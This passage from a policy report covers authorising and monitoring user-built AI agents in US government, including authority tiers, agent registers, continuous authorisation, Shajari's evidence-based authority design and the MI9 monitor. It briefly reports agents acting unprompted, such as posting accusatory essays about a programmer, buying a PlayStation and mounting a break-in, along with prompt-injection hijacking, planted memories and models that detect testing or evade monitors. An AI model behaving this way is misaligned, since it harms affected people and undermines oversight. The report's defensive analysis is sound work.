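Congress may add to these plans. A May draft of the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would require the department's AI office to create a framework for rapidly authorising and governing AI systems on its shared platforms. The committee's summary does not specify whether each agent that a user builds would count as an AI system. If each did, the framework would cover several hundred thousand agents rather than a few dozen products.

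### Who answers for a harmful agent

Suppose an agent in the benefits office emails one claimant's medical certificates to another claimant. The caseworker who built the agent, the manager who runs the platform and the official who signed the platform's authorisation could each blame the others.

The Department of Defense puts much of the responsibility on software developers. Under an instruction in force since 8 September, they remain "fully accountable" for code they generate or modify with AI, as Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*. They must treat AI-generated code as unverified, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to a function critical to security or safety. Developers must also record the models and versions they used, which would help investigators after a failure.

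It is unclear whether this covers someone who builds an agent by describing a task in ordinary language, since that person may never see any code. The Marine Corps' rule that users answer for whatever they produce with GenAI.mil is broader, but it seems unfair if the platform let a caseworker connect an agent to a mailbox and a hidden instruction then hijacked the agent. Someone who can't program cannot be expected to find a weakness that professional testers may need many attempts to expose.

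The platform's owner should answer for the limits the platform is meant to enforce. If the platform was supposed to block email to outsiders and didn't, the caseworker is not to blame. Carroll notes that the accountability of shared IT services depends on the terms of their contracts, so an agency needs to settle those terms before an incident.

The official is accountable for accepting the risk. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, compared the use of AI to giving a child a gun, because whoever hands it over remains responsible for the consequences. An official who allowed any user to build an agent with access to email is responsible for each of those agents, even if nobody mentioned it to them. But the penalty for a poor decision is uncertain. Carroll says that approving a system quickly can put an official at risk if there is a breach, but she gives no example of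 an official who was penalised.

The fairest way to divide responsibility is to hold each person accountable for the choices they controlled. The caseworker chose the agent's purpose, instructions and connections, the platform's owner built the limits, and the official decided that agents within those limits could run without further review. Investigators would need good records to tell which of these choices caused a failure. The House draft would help by creating a programme to report and track AI incidents across the Department of Defense.

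The division fails if the authorisation package never mentioned email, because then nobody knowingly accepted the risk. Responsibility would pass to the agency head, whom the Office of Management and Budget's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) makes "ultimately responsible" for the security of software on the agency's network. Congress could then question the agency head after a leak, but an agency head is in no position to notice beforehand that a caseworker has connected an agent to a mailbox.

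## Approving agents by class and level of authority

The main alternative to approving only the platform, or examining every agent, is to sort agents by what they can do. An agency approves the safer kinds as a class and keeps its experts' time for the agents that could do the most harm. If connecting an agent to a new mailbox moved it into a category that needs review, someone would be more likely to notice the connection.

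### Three levels of authority

Gleb Tsipursky's September opinion piece in FedScoop, which distinguished drafting an email from sending one, proposes an "authority ladder" with three levels.

| Level | What the agent may do | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Read approved information, analyse it and propose something for a person to act on | Ordinary rules on data, privacy and accuracy, plus human review |
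| Bounded | Take reversible actions in a tightly limited environment | Short-lived credentials, minimal access, a full log of actions, and set points where a person must approve before the agent enters a more important system |
| Consequential | Run code in live systems, reach sensitive networks, write to outsiders without review, alter important records, or make decisions with legal, financial, security or operational consequences | Independent tests of capability and security, strong isolation, continuous monitoring, quick cancellation of credentials, and a rehearsed response to incidents |

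Tsipursky bases the strictest controls on the July break-in at Hugging Face, in which an AI agent took about 17,600 actions over several days. Many failed, but the agent kept finding new routes as defenders closed the old ones. To stop an agent that fast, defenders need to be able to cancel its credentials immediately.

Consequential agents can also cause trouble in more ordinary ways. Breaking Defense describes an agent that, apparently without being told to, wrote and posted essays accusing a programmer of "prejudice" against AIs after the programmer refused its code change. Another agent, running a vending machine for the Wall Street Journal, bought a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes". Neither did great damage, but both acted on the outside world before anyone could object.

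The ladder does not define "reversible" or "important". A benefits office can restore a suspended claim with one click, but the claimant may already have missed a rent payment. Agencies should therefore treat an action as reversible only if its effects on people can be undone. Tsipursky argues for the ladder but reports no trial of it.

The levels could also serve as stages because, according to TechInformed, the six cyber agencies treat low-risk tasks as a starting point for wider autonomy. The benefits office could run an agent at the advisory level for three months and compare its drafts with the letters caseworkers sent. The office would then have some evidence for deciding whether to let the agent send letters itself.

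### The authority statement

Tsipursky wants every agentic system to come with an authority statement, which lists its credentials, network reach, right to run code, access to data, ability to contact outsiders, and the actions it can take without approval. Statements for three agents in the benefits office might look like this:

| | Drafts replies | Files incoming letters | Updates bank details |
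|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Its own, read-only | Its own, renewed hourly | Its own, issued for one claim at a time |
| Network reach | The platform only | The document store | The document store and the payment system |
| Right to run code | None | None | None |
| Access to data | Letters the caseworker uploads | Scanned letters and claim numbers | Claim records and bank details |
| Contact with outsiders | None | None | Confirmation emails to claimants |
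| Actions without approval | None | Moving a letter between folders | Changing an account number once the bank confirms the holder's name |
| Level | Advisory | Bounded | Consequential |

The statement is useful only if it lists what the agent can do, which may be more than its builder intends. In the Canadian guide's case study, a builder writing from memory would probably have left out the drafting agent's power to close cases. The platform's software should fill in the six entries from the agent's actual permissions, and the builder should add only the agent's purpose.

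Tsipursky proposes that contracting officers and agencies' chief information officers approve any increase in an agent's authority. This suits a product that an agency buys. But no contracting officer is involved when a caseworker builds an agent in an afternoon, so the platform would have to detect the increase and send it to a reviewer.

### Approving a class once

Type authorisation uses one decision to cover many identical copies of a system. Agents with different instructions are not identical, but an official could still authorise them this way by approving a template. The template would fix the model, tools, permissions and logging, while builders would write their own instructions and choose files from a permitted set.

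If the official judges the template by the worst that its permissions allow, differences in wording between the copies do not change the result, because the copies all have the same permissions. An assessor could then test the template thoroughly once instead of testing thousands of agents briefly.

For the drafting agents, the conditions might be that an agent reads only files its user has uploaded, saves only to that user's folder and cannot send anything. The platform should refuse to run an agent that breaks a condition. If the platform relied on builders to report changes, the authorisation would soon cover agents the official had never considered.

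Bounded agents would need a separate template for each kind of job, such as filing letters or booking rooms. A reviewer would also have to check each agent briefly, because an action that is harmless in one office may matter in another. Misfiling a letter is a nuisance in most teams, but in a team that handles deadlines it could cause a claimant to lose an appeal.

Consequential agents should not get class approval, because the harm they can do and the safeguards they need depend on the particular job.

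### A register of agents

An agency can't approve agents by class unless it knows which agents it has and which class each belongs to. Australia's recommended register already covers each agent's owner, purpose and access. Class approval would require several more entries:

- the agent's level, and who or what assigned it;
- the template it came from, and the versions of its model and tools;
- the places where it saves its output, so that staff can see which other agents read it;
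- the number of people who use it and how often, because a rarely used agent can become one that a whole office depends on;
- the date of its last review, and whether it is still in use.

The US government's annual inventory of AI use cases is a register of sorts. *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* (Smith, 2026) counts 3,611 entries from 56 agencies for 2025. Agencies can now report widely used commercial tools as a category, which leaves individual entries for more specialised and high-impact uses. This is sensible for an inventory of uses, but an agent that someone builds with a common commercial tool could end up without its own entry.

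The inventory also leaves out the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Staff on GenAI.mil initially built agents at a rate that would match the inventory's full-year count of AI uses in about 30 hours. People filling in an annual form could not keep up, so the platform would have to create an inventory entry whenever a user saved an agent.

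Definitions also affect the count. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425 in a year, which the agency attributed to changes in reporting rather than a large increase in use. FedScoop also found that agencies differ substantially in disclosing high-impact uses. Some of this variation reflects differences in their work, since a hospital system makes more decisions about health than a space agency does. But it is also a reason not to let each office interpret the levels for itself.

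### NIST's planned overlays

NIST is developing control overlays for AI systems, which could save agencies from writing their own controls for each class of agent. An overlay is a full set of controls and guidance that adapts a standard baseline to a particular kind of system, as NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* explains. For example, an overlay for agents could take the moderate baseline and specify how its access controls apply to an agent's tools.

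NIST (2025) released a concept paper for AI overlays on 14 August 2025. The project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, lists five proposed uses, including single agents and multi-agent systems. In January 2026 NIST released an annotated outline for predictive AI, which forecasts or classifies. In early December 2026, the page still had no draft overlay for either type of agent system.

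The page's latest update, on 20 October, renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS to comply with the September executive order on terminology. According to National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* (2026), the new term covers the same technologies for now, and agencies need not reissue older documents. Authorising officials therefore have nothing new to apply as a result of the name change.

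Even the finished overlays may not provide levels of authority, because the proposed uses are divided by whether there is one agent or several, not by whether an agent advises or acts. The agency would start from the same single-agent overlay for the drafting agent and the agent that updates bank details, and would have to tailor it for each.

### The defence department's tailoring guide

On 14 July 2025, the Department of Defense issued the second version of its guide to adapting the RMF for AI (DoD, 2025). The guide divides an AI system into a model and an infrastructure layer (the computers and software that host the model). Only the infrastructure layer needs an ATO, but staff must still assess the model's security through a shorter procedure called Assess Only and add the results to the infrastructure's authorisation package.

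Adding a model to an approved system typically does not require a new authorisation. The authorising official has the final say, and a change in the system's risk should lead to a new decision. Officials are not responsible for how well a model performs, although the guide says performance figures should inform their decisions.

A user-built agent doesn't fit this division well. Its instructions, tools and permissions are neither a new model nor new infrastructure, so staff could read the guide as requiring no review of the agent. The guide's main chapters describe different procedures for AI on an organisation's own servers, in a cloud, in a weapon or on a small device in the field. They don't set levels based on what an agent may do, and they let each defence organisation decide how much risk to tolerate.

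DoD comes close to requiring an authority statement in one case. When an AI system exchanges information with a system outside its authorisation boundary, DoD requires a security agreement that describes the interaction and the authorities involved. The agreement is partly meant to stop network defenders from mistaking the AI's activity for an attack. If an agent had access to a claims database on another system, the official could learn much of what matters from this agreement.

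Ten weeks after the guide appeared, the Department of War (2025) announced a five-phase Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct. Breaking Defense's *DoD issues replacement for risk management framework* (2025) reports that the construct is meant to replace the RMF, which the guide adapts and which the department criticised for relying on static checklists and manual processes. The division between an authorised platform and an assessed model could survive the change, but officials should not assume that the guide's detailed steps will.

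### High-impact AI under M-25-21

Civilian agencies have a stricter rule, based on the decisions that AI affects. Under OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on matters such as people's rights, their safety or their access to government services. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it is used to decide whether someone still qualifies for a benefit. An agency that disagrees about a particular use must explain why in writing to its chief AI officer.

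Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for high-impact AI:

- test it before deployment, in conditions that reflect its expected use;
- complete an impact assessment;
- monitor its performance and any harm it causes;
- train the people who operate it;
- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
- give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate;
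- let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

Agencies had until April 2026 to document these practices, and must stop using AI that does not comply. Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer has certified them. The chief AI officer can also waive a practice if following it would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work.

The impact assessment needs an independent reviewer who took no part in development and a signature from the person who accepts the risk. OMB states that this acceptance is separate from the ATO and does not replace it. It also wants the risk accepted at the lowest appropriate level, preferably by someone responsible for the results of the work. The head of benefit payments could therefore sign for the agent that updates bank details, while the authorising official would remain responsible for the system's security.

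This would ease the shortage of authorising officials, but each signatory might assume that the other had reviewed the agent's permissions. Sending both the same authority statement would reduce that danger. M-25-21 also supports approval by class, because it tells agencies to streamline approvals, where possible, for closely related uses with similar risks.

The memorandum was still in force on 27 August 2026, when the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, applied it to hiring. It may not cover GenAI.mil, because it excludes AI that is part of a national security system, and Carroll associates the platform's IL5 approval with such systems.

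High-impact AI and consequential agents are overlapping categories. An agent that restarts servers can be consequential even if it makes no decisions about anyone's rights, and an advisory agent can be high-impact if people base decisions on what it writes. An agency needs to consider both what an agent can do and how much its output influences decisions.

### How much review the classes save

Suppose the department sorts the 103,000 agents from April into the three levels. Software checks the advisory agents, and people review the rest. The shares and review times are invented.

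| Level | Share | Agents | Review of each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | 95% | 97,850 | Automatic | 0 |
| Bounded | 4.9% | 5,047 | 2 hours | 10,094 |
| Consequential | 0.1% | 103 | 80 hours | 8,240 |
| All agents | 100% | 103,000 | | 18,334 |

Approving agents by class and level of authority would take about 11 person-years, compared with 61 for spending an hour on every agent. The most dangerous agents would also get far more than an hour each. If two dozen authorising officials shared the 103 consequential agents, each would sign for about four and have time to read the authorisation packages.

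The reduction in work depends heavily on the share of agents that are consequential. If that share were 1% instead of 0.1%, and the bounded share stayed the same, the work would rise to about 54 person-years. The work also grows with the number of agents. CDAO had counted "hundreds of thousands" by June, and reviewing half a million with the original shares would take about 52 person-years. An agency could lower both figures by making consequential permissions hard to obtain, so that people requested them only when a job required them.

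Misclassifying agents is a greater danger than the workload. If 0.5% of the advisory agents belong in a higher class, about 490 agents that need human review will not get it. If they split between the higher classes in the same proportion as the reviewed agents, about 480 would be bounded and ten consequential. In the worst case, all 490 would be consequential, and the department would have nearly five unreviewed consequential agents for every reviewed one.

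Checking every advisory agent by hand to find the misfiled ones would take about 24,500 hours at 15 minutes each, which is more than the rest of the scheme takes and would defeat its purpose. Checking a random sample of 600 would take only 150 hours and have a 95% chance of finding at least one misfiled agent, but it would find only three on average.

The sample is still worth taking because the few misclassified agents it finds may reveal why the sorting went wrong. If all three had a calendar tool that could also send invitations to outsiders, staff could search the register for all other agents with that tool and reclassify them together. Reviewers would still need to sample again, because agents misclassified for other reasons would remain.

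### An advisory agent that everyone follows

Suppose an agent in the benefits office recommends whether to accept or refuse each claim. It can't change a record, and a caseworker makes every decision, so its permissions place it in the advisory class. But if the caseworkers always follow its recommendations, then in practice the agent decides the claims.

Under OPM's hiring memorandum, AI can summarise a candidate's documents without the use counting as high-impact if the deciding official independently reviews the underlying record, according to MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring*. If officials merely ratify the output, the use is high-impact. OPM also says that human review does not by itself make a use lower risk.

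The rule is sound, but the classification then depends on how carefully busy people read. The memorandum is also meant to encourage more use of AI. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that OPM thinks AI that supports the evaluation of applicants likely falls outside the high-impact category. An agency could reach that conclusion in good faith when it introduces a tool, and find a year later that its staff have stopped opening the files.

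The office could test whether caseworkers are checking the agent's recommendations by planting wrong ones in 50 test files and counting how many they correct. If they correct 45, they are probably checking. If they correct five, the office should treat the agent as high-impact and review it as closely as a consequential one, even though its permissions have not changed. A high rate of agreement wouldn't prove that caseworkers had stopped checking, because they should agree with an agent that is usually right.

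### Two harmless agents that are dangerous together

Two agents that each look safe alone can expose confidential information when they share data. For example, an advisory agent summarises medical certificates and saves the summaries in a team's shared folder for caseworkers to check. A bounded agent reads the same folder and posts a weekly digest of new procedures on the department's intranet, where staff can delete it at any time. When a reviewer approved the bounded agent, the folder contained only notes about procedures. Now the two agents could publish claimants' diagnoses to thousands of staff without any attacker.

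CISA, one of the six agencies behind the April guidance, warns about interconnected agents. But Tsipursky's ladder classifies each system separately, and the defence guide's security agreements cover only connections that cross an authorisation boundary. Two agents on the same platform could therefore exchange files without triggering either check. NIST's overlay for several agents would be a good place for a rule on such exchanges, if NIST publishes it.

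A register that recorded where each agent reads and writes would let software look for such chains. The software could add up everything the linked agents can read and do, and assign them the level that a single agent with all those powers would have. In this example, the linked agents can together read medical certificates and publish to the intranet, so they would go to a reviewer. The same check would catch a builder who had split a consequential agent into two bounded ones to avoid an 80-hour review.

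The drawback is that a popular shared folder could link hundreds of agents and put them all in the highest class. The office could separate them by giving each agent its own folder, or by having a person approve each file before other agents can read it. Either would inconvenience staff somewhat, but much less than reviewing hundreds of agents as though each were consequential.

### An agent that gains a tool

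If a caseworker gives the drafting agent a tool for sending email, the agent no longer fits its template. OMB counts a change in an AI application's function as a significant modification if it alters the AI's impact enough to make earlier evaluations misleading, and letting the agent send what it drafts would surely qualify. The platform should block the tool until someone has reviewed the agent at its new level of authority, but the agent can keep drafting in the meantime.

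Changes that a supplier makes to a tool are harder to catch. Suppose a calendar tool can only read appointments, and then an update lets it invite people from outside the agency. Every agent with that tool can now contact outsiders, even though no builder has changed anything and the tool's name in the register is the same. To prevent this, the register would have to list each tool's functions separately, and the platform would have to keep a new function switched off until someone had decided which level it belonged to.

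## Changes after approval and continuous authorisation

An agent can change in several ways after an official has accepted its risk. A tool may gain a function, a provider may replace the model, a caseworker may edit the instructions or add a data source, and the agent may build up memories as it works. Someone will examine the agent again only if the rules treat the change as significant and a person or a program notices it.

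### What counts as a significant change

NIST defines a significant change as one "likely to substantively affect the security or privacy posture of a system", and FedRAMP has adopted this definition. Each agency decides what "substantively" means, and it has a reason to set a high threshold because a significant change can lead to another review. OWASP's *NIST SP 800 37r1 FPD Appendix F* (2009) contains reviewers' comments on the final public draft of NIST's 2010 guide to the RMF. One reviewer, Walter Houser, wrote that many people had concluded that no change needed to count as significant, largely to avoid reauthorisation. He also feared that listing examples would lead agencies to delay valuable upgrades.

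FedRAMP now gives cloud providers such a list. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sorts changes into four types:

| Type of change | Example | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Regular security patches | Nothing; these need no formal notice |
| Adaptive | Adding a model to an AI service that is already approved | Notify customers within 10 business days after finishing |
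| Transformative | Adding an AI capability that affects federal data in a new way | Notify customers 30 and 10 business days beforehand, and again after finishing and after testing |
| Certification class | Moving the service to a higher class | Get a new assessment |

FedRAMP's *Delivering significant change* (2026) presented notification as an alternative to the older process, in which providers asked for permission to make a change. FedRAMP can still require advance approval as part of a corrective action plan or a similar agreement. Providers that already hold certifications must follow the new rules from 1 January 2027, with a grace period, but can adopt them earlier.

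An agency may therefore learn about an added model two weeks after its agents started using it. In that time, a platform as busy as GenAI.mil was in April would run about 360,000 agent sessions.

### Five changes to one agent

Suppose the benefits office approved its reply-drafting agent in March. By June, the provider has installed a new version of the model. A caseworker has changed the instruction "ask for any missing certificate" to "if a certificate is missing, say the claim has lapsed". A colleague has given the agent an email tool and access to a folder of medical certificates. The agent has also saved notes on 900 letters.

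| Change | Review under today's rules | Who would probably notice first |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Usually none beforehand; the provider sends a notice | The provider, then whoever reads the notice |
| Edited instruction | Almost certainly none | The caseworker who edited it |
| Added email tool | Should count as significant, because the agent can now contact outsiders | The colleague who added it, unless the platform blocks it |
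| New data source | Likely if the folder belongs to another system, unlikely otherwise | The folder's owner, if the owner has to grant access |
| Accumulated memory | None | Nobody |

FedRAMP's rules cover only the new model, because the provider is not responsible for the other changes. The agency has to apply its own definition to those changes.

The edited instruction could do the most harm to claimants, but it doesn't change any permissions or connections, so a register of tools and data sources would not show it. Under Canada's guide, departments should reassess an agent when its tools, data, permissions or scope change. The edit would trigger a reassessment only if someone regarded it as a change of scope.

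Changes to memory are harder still, because nobody decides to make them. An attacker could put a sentence in a letter in April, the agent could save it as a note, and the note could influence a reply in June. The agency could limit how long memories last, or have someone read a sample of them. An official can also list all five changes in the authorisation's terms as triggers for a review, but the platform would have to detect them.

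### Continuous authorisation in the Department of Defense

Continuous authorisation is supposed to catch changes sooner by keeping evidence up to date. In February 2022, the Department of Defense set three conditions for it. A system's owner must monitor its security controls continuously, be able to respond to attacks in real time, and develop software using an approved DevSecOps design.

The Army CIO's *Army Transition to Continuous Authority to Operate* (2024) turns these conditions into a procedure. The system must already have an ATO, and its developers must use certified platforms and pipelines. The system's owner then sets up monitoring that gathers security logs and compares them with thresholds that the authorising official has approved. Dashboards show the results, staff receive alerts when something needs their attention, and software carries out some defensive responses that officials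 have approved in advance. The monitoring also tracks each program's list of software components, so that staff can react when someone finds a flaw in one of them.

The authorising official requests continuous authorisation, but the Army's chief information officer decides whether to grant it. If it is granted, developers can release software as often as they need without completing the lengthy RMF tasks each time.

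The Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which the Department of War announced on 24 September 2025, would extend continuous monitoring across the department. GovCIO Media & Research's *New DOW Cyber Construct Aims for ‘Machine-Speed’ Defense* lists the construct's phases as design, build, test, onboard and operate. The construct's tenets include automation, better training and the ability to survive attacks, according to the DoD CIO. Shery Thomas, an IT officer at Navy Installations Command, told GovCIO Media & Research that the biggest hurdle was getting people to stop thinking in terms of a three-year approval.

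The rules have lagged behind the announcement. Federal News Network's *NAVWAR cyber directorate’s mission to secure, survive, comply* (2026) reported in February that the department had not yet released its update to the RMF. In June, Kirsten Davies expected changes later in the year. In July, the public library of her office, now called DoW CIO, still listed the RMF instruction and the 2022 memo but no document named after the construct. An authorising official in late 2026 therefore probably still works under the RMF.

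The department also lacks some of the information it needs to make decisions continuously. On 2 December, Ryan McArthur, a director in Davies's office, said he could not make decisions from three-month-old spreadsheets. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Seeks to Modernize IT Beyond Network Consolidation* reports that he wanted a better real-time view of the department's assets, identities and networks. He also wanted to simplify the department's IT before automating more of it.

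### What this monitoring misses

The Army's criteria mainly concern vulnerable components, development pipeline settings and signs of an attack. Suppose the benefits office's acting agent enters a thief's account number in a claim. The component list is unchanged, a scan finds no new flaw, every setting matches the approved configuration, and the log contains a change that the agent had permission to make.

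The Army's monitoring covers all logs relevant to security, so it could include agents' logs, but somebody would have to decide what harmful behaviour looks like in them and set thresholds for it. Kroger (2026), in *Continuous delivery, continuous advantage*, calls scans "the easy part" and argues that real monitoring also covers people's procedures and physical controls. Kroger writes for Rise8, a software contractor that sells this kind of work, but the Army's own list supports the point.

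For an agent, behavioural monitoring would add checks on:

- the records it opens and changes, compared with the task someone gave it;
- the order of its actions, such as whether an approval came before a payment;
- the requests that the platform refused, and what the agent tried next;
- how often it uses each tool while its job stays the same;
- what it saves in memory or passes to other agents;
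- what becomes of its work, such as how many drafts caseworkers correct and how many decisions claimants overturn on appeal.

The last check is the most likely to expose the edited instruction, because claimants would complain that they had never let their claims lapse, but it is also the slowest. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that AI models are becoming harder to monitor, so some of the other checks may become less reliable.

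The speed of incident response also matters. *DOW CIO Issues Memo on Cybersecurity Service Provider Certification Requirements* (Edwards, 2026) describes a July memo that gives the teams monitoring defence systems up to 72 hours to triage an incident. At April's rate, GenAI.mil would run about 77,000 agent sessions in that time.

Rachel Bondi, a technology chief at the Naval Information Warfare Systems Command, told Federal News Network that her organisation cares about how long it takes to spot an intruder, remove the intruder and return to normal. An agency could time the same three steps for a misbehaving agent. Anthropic took ten weeks to complete the first step alone, noticing the problem, in the case of the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

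### Shajari's design for adjusting authority

Monitoring produces evidence, but an agency still needs a way to turn that evidence into limits on the agent. Shajari, an independent researcher in Canada, proposes one in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026). The paper uses "effective authority" to mean what an agent may do now, given the current evidence, which may be much less than its tools make possible.

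1. The organisation collects evidence, such as test results. An item counts only if it is valid, meaning genuine and still in date, and applicable, meaning that it fits present conditions.
2. The evidence that counts supports claims, such as "this agent trades safely in a normal market".
3. The person or organisation responsible for the agent sets a ceiling, which is the most the agent may ever do. A separate policy determines how much authority the claims justify.
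4. Software calculates the agent's effective authority. It can shrink and recover but never exceeds the ceiling.
5. Each time effective authority changes, a version number goes up by one. Every approved action carries the number that was current when it was approved, and a checkpoint refuses any action whose number is out of date.

In simplified notation, the evidence that counts is

E* = {e in E : Valid(e, t) and Applicable(e, X)}

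and the agent's effective authority is

A_eff = F(A, X, E*, C, P), where A_eff ≤ A

E is all the evidence, t is the time and X is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. C is the set of claims that E* supports, P is the policy and A is the ceiling. The sign ≤ means "no more permissive in any respect". F stands for the organisation's own rules, so the formula doesn't determine how cautious those rules are.

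Authorisation packages often contain evidence that is still valid but no longer applicable. If the benefits office tested its agent in March and the provider replaced the model in June, the test report is still valid, but it describes a different agent. Shajari applies the same reasoning to agents that change themselves. If a trading agent revises its memory and skills, tests of the earlier version may no longer apply, even though the agent has the same name and login.

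Evidence can also stop applying when conditions change, even if the agent hasn't. An agent tested in a calm market may need tighter limits in a crash. A benefits agent tested on ordinary letters might need closer supervision after a flood, when thousands of people send in unusual claims.

This would fit the ATO fairly well. An authorising official could approve the ceiling and the policy, and software could adjust each agent's authority below that ceiling. The official would still have accepted the risk of all authority up to the ceiling, but agents would use the riskier authority only while current evidence supported it.

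### An approval that has gone out of date

An approval can become outdated before the action is carried out. In Shajari's example, a trading agent gets approval for an order under version 41, and the order is queued. Before a program sends it to the broker, new evidence leads to a lower trading limit for the agent, and the version changes to 42. If the program relied on the earlier approval, it would place an order that the agent may no longer be allowed to make. A checkpoint that compares the two version numbers blocks the order.

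The agent may then submit another request, which the system checks under version 42. If the limit had fallen from $10,000 to $1,000, an order for $8,000 would fail, but one for $500 could go through. Nobody had edited a policy or withdrawn a permission, so a system that responded only to such changes could have let the old order through.

The same check would help the benefits office if it processed changes to bank details overnight. An agent might get approval for a change at noon and lose the authority to make such changes at 3 p.m., after staff discovered a prompt injection. The checkpoint would block the change that night despite the earlier approval.

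The drawback is that one version number covers everything an agent may do. If the office reduced an agent's payment limit, the agent's pending approvals for filing letters would also lapse. Shajari suggests separate numbers for separate tasks as a possible extension. The design also includes an optional second number for withdrawing approval for one action without changing the agent's general authority, but the prototype doesn't enforce it.

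A version check also can't recall a payment that a bank has already accepted. The strongest protection is to compare the numbers and make the change in a single database transaction, so that nothing can happen in between. The benefits office could do this with its own records, but for payments it would need the bank's cooperation.

### What Shajari tested

Shajari built a prototype on open-source trading software with a simulated broker. The main tests worked as intended:

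| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| The agent requests a type of trade outside its permissions | The system refuses |
| Someone replaces the model with a less tested one | The agent's authority shrinks |
| The market leaves the tested conditions, then returns | The order limit falls from $10,000 to $1,000 and live trading stops; the earlier authority returns later |
| Two policies use the same evidence | One allows orders up to $1,000 and no live trading; the other allows live orders up to $5,000 |
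| Someone changes the dashboard's colour theme | Nothing changes, and existing approvals remain good |
| An approval from version 1 arrives under version 2 | The system refuses before contacting the simulated broker |

In the changing-market test, the ceiling was $30,000 throughout, but the agent never had permission to place live orders above $10,000. The authority an agent receives can therefore be far below its ceiling.

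These controlled tests in one simulated setting show that the software follows its rules, but not that the rules prevent harm. The test of an outdated approval used versions 1 and 2 and presented the approval directly to the checkpoint, so Shajari has not tested the queue in the example with versions 41 and 42. Shajari also has not tested behavioural monitoring, changes to memory, gradual increases in authority or real outside providers, most of which an office agent would need.

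The design also depends on someone noticing the change. If the benefits office doesn't know that an agent's memory contains a planted instruction, the agent keeps its authority and its version number stays current. The design doesn't reveal whether an agent behaves differently during a test either, which is a concern with models that often suspect they are being tested.

Computing time is unlikely to be an obstacle. In a separate speed test, a recalculation averaged 3.6 millionths of a second, so software could in principle recalculate authority for all 103,000 agents in under half a second. That estimate excludes the time needed to gather the evidence and decide which conditions each test result depends on. Staff could do this once for each template, but hardly for every agent.

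### MI9 and the monitoring of behaviour

*MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), a framework written at the bank Barclays, focuses more on what agents do. It records three kinds of events: an agent's plans, goals and use of memory; its actions; and its exchanges with people and other agents. It then checks these events against rules about their order. In one example, a manager must approve a bank transfer within 60 seconds of the agent's request, or the system reports a violation.

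MI9 also looks for drift, which is a change in behaviour while the agent's goal stays the same. One of its measures, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares how often the agent takes each kind of action in two periods:

JSD = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

Here p is an action's earlier share, q is its later share and m is the average of the two. The result is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two periods have no actions in common.

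The divergence measure is better at detecting a new pattern of behaviour than a single harmful act. Suppose 90% of a filing agent's actions in March were reading letters and 10% were moving them. In June, 60% are reading letters, 10% are moving them and 30% are searching claim records. The divergence is about 0.17, which might prompt someone to ask why the agent has started searching claims. But if the acting agent replaces one correct account number with a thief's, its mix of actions stays the same and the divergence is 0.

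MI9 sets an agent's level of monitoring by scoring 12 abilities from 0 to 3 and dividing the total by 36. The abilities concern autonomy, adaptability and continuity over time, so an agent's access to sensitive records does not directly raise its score. An agent that follows a fixed procedure to change bank details might score 6 out of 36, or 0.17, and fall into the lowest of the four tiers. An agency that used this score would also need to classify agents by their authority.

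| | Shajari | MI9 |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Does current evidence still justify the agent's authority? | Is the agent behaving in a way that breaks a rule or departs from its usual pattern? |
| Response | Recalculates what the agent may do | Chooses among four levels of restriction |
| Approvals issued earlier | Refuses them if the version has changed | Can revoke permissions during a task, but has no version number of this kind |
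| Agents that start other agents | Leaves risks from combined actions to later work | Tracks delegation and can revoke permissions down the chain |
| Tests | A trading prototype with a simulated broker | 1,033 synthetic scenarios |

Wang and colleagues report that MI9 detected 99.8% of violations, compared with 94.0% and 68.5% for two combinations of existing tools. It blocked only 58% of attempted violations as they happened, which is the more important figure for payments. Gemini models wrote the scenarios, produced the logs and judged the results, so the tests may have been easier than monitoring real agents. MI9 also received events about planning and memory that the other tools did not.

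In practice, some agent software exposes mainly actions, which would give MI9 less data to monitor. When events arrive too late or out of order, MI9 is designed to risk missing a violation rather than halt legitimate work. That choice suits an agent that files letters better than one that pays claims.

The two designs could work together. Shajari's system could use MI9's alerts as evidence when deciding whether to reduce the agent's authority.

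### Stopping one agent, a class or a whole model

An authorising official can rescind a platform's ATO, but on GenAI.mil that would stop all the agents along with everything else the platform does. An agency needs ways to shut down only part of a platform, and it has to build them before an incident.

| What to stop | How | What could keep running |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | Cancel its credentials and its scheduled tasks | Copies that colleagues have made, and agents it has started |
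| A class of agents | Disable the template or the tool they share | Agents that someone built another way to do the same job |
| Every agent on a model | Block the model at the platform's gateway | Agents that use the model on other platforms, under other officials |

Cancelling one agent's credentials works only if the agent has its own. If it uses a caseworker's login, the office has to lock out the caseworker too. Staff also have to deal with tasks already in a queue, and a version check would help with that. To stop a class of agents, they need a register of which template each agent came from. A model-wide stop is the right response to a fault that many agents share, but it interrupts agents that were working properly.

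Moving the agents to another model is itself a significant change, even though it may seem less disruptive, because the replacement may not have been tested with those instructions and tools. The agency could test a backup model in advance, or limit agents on an untested model to writing drafts.

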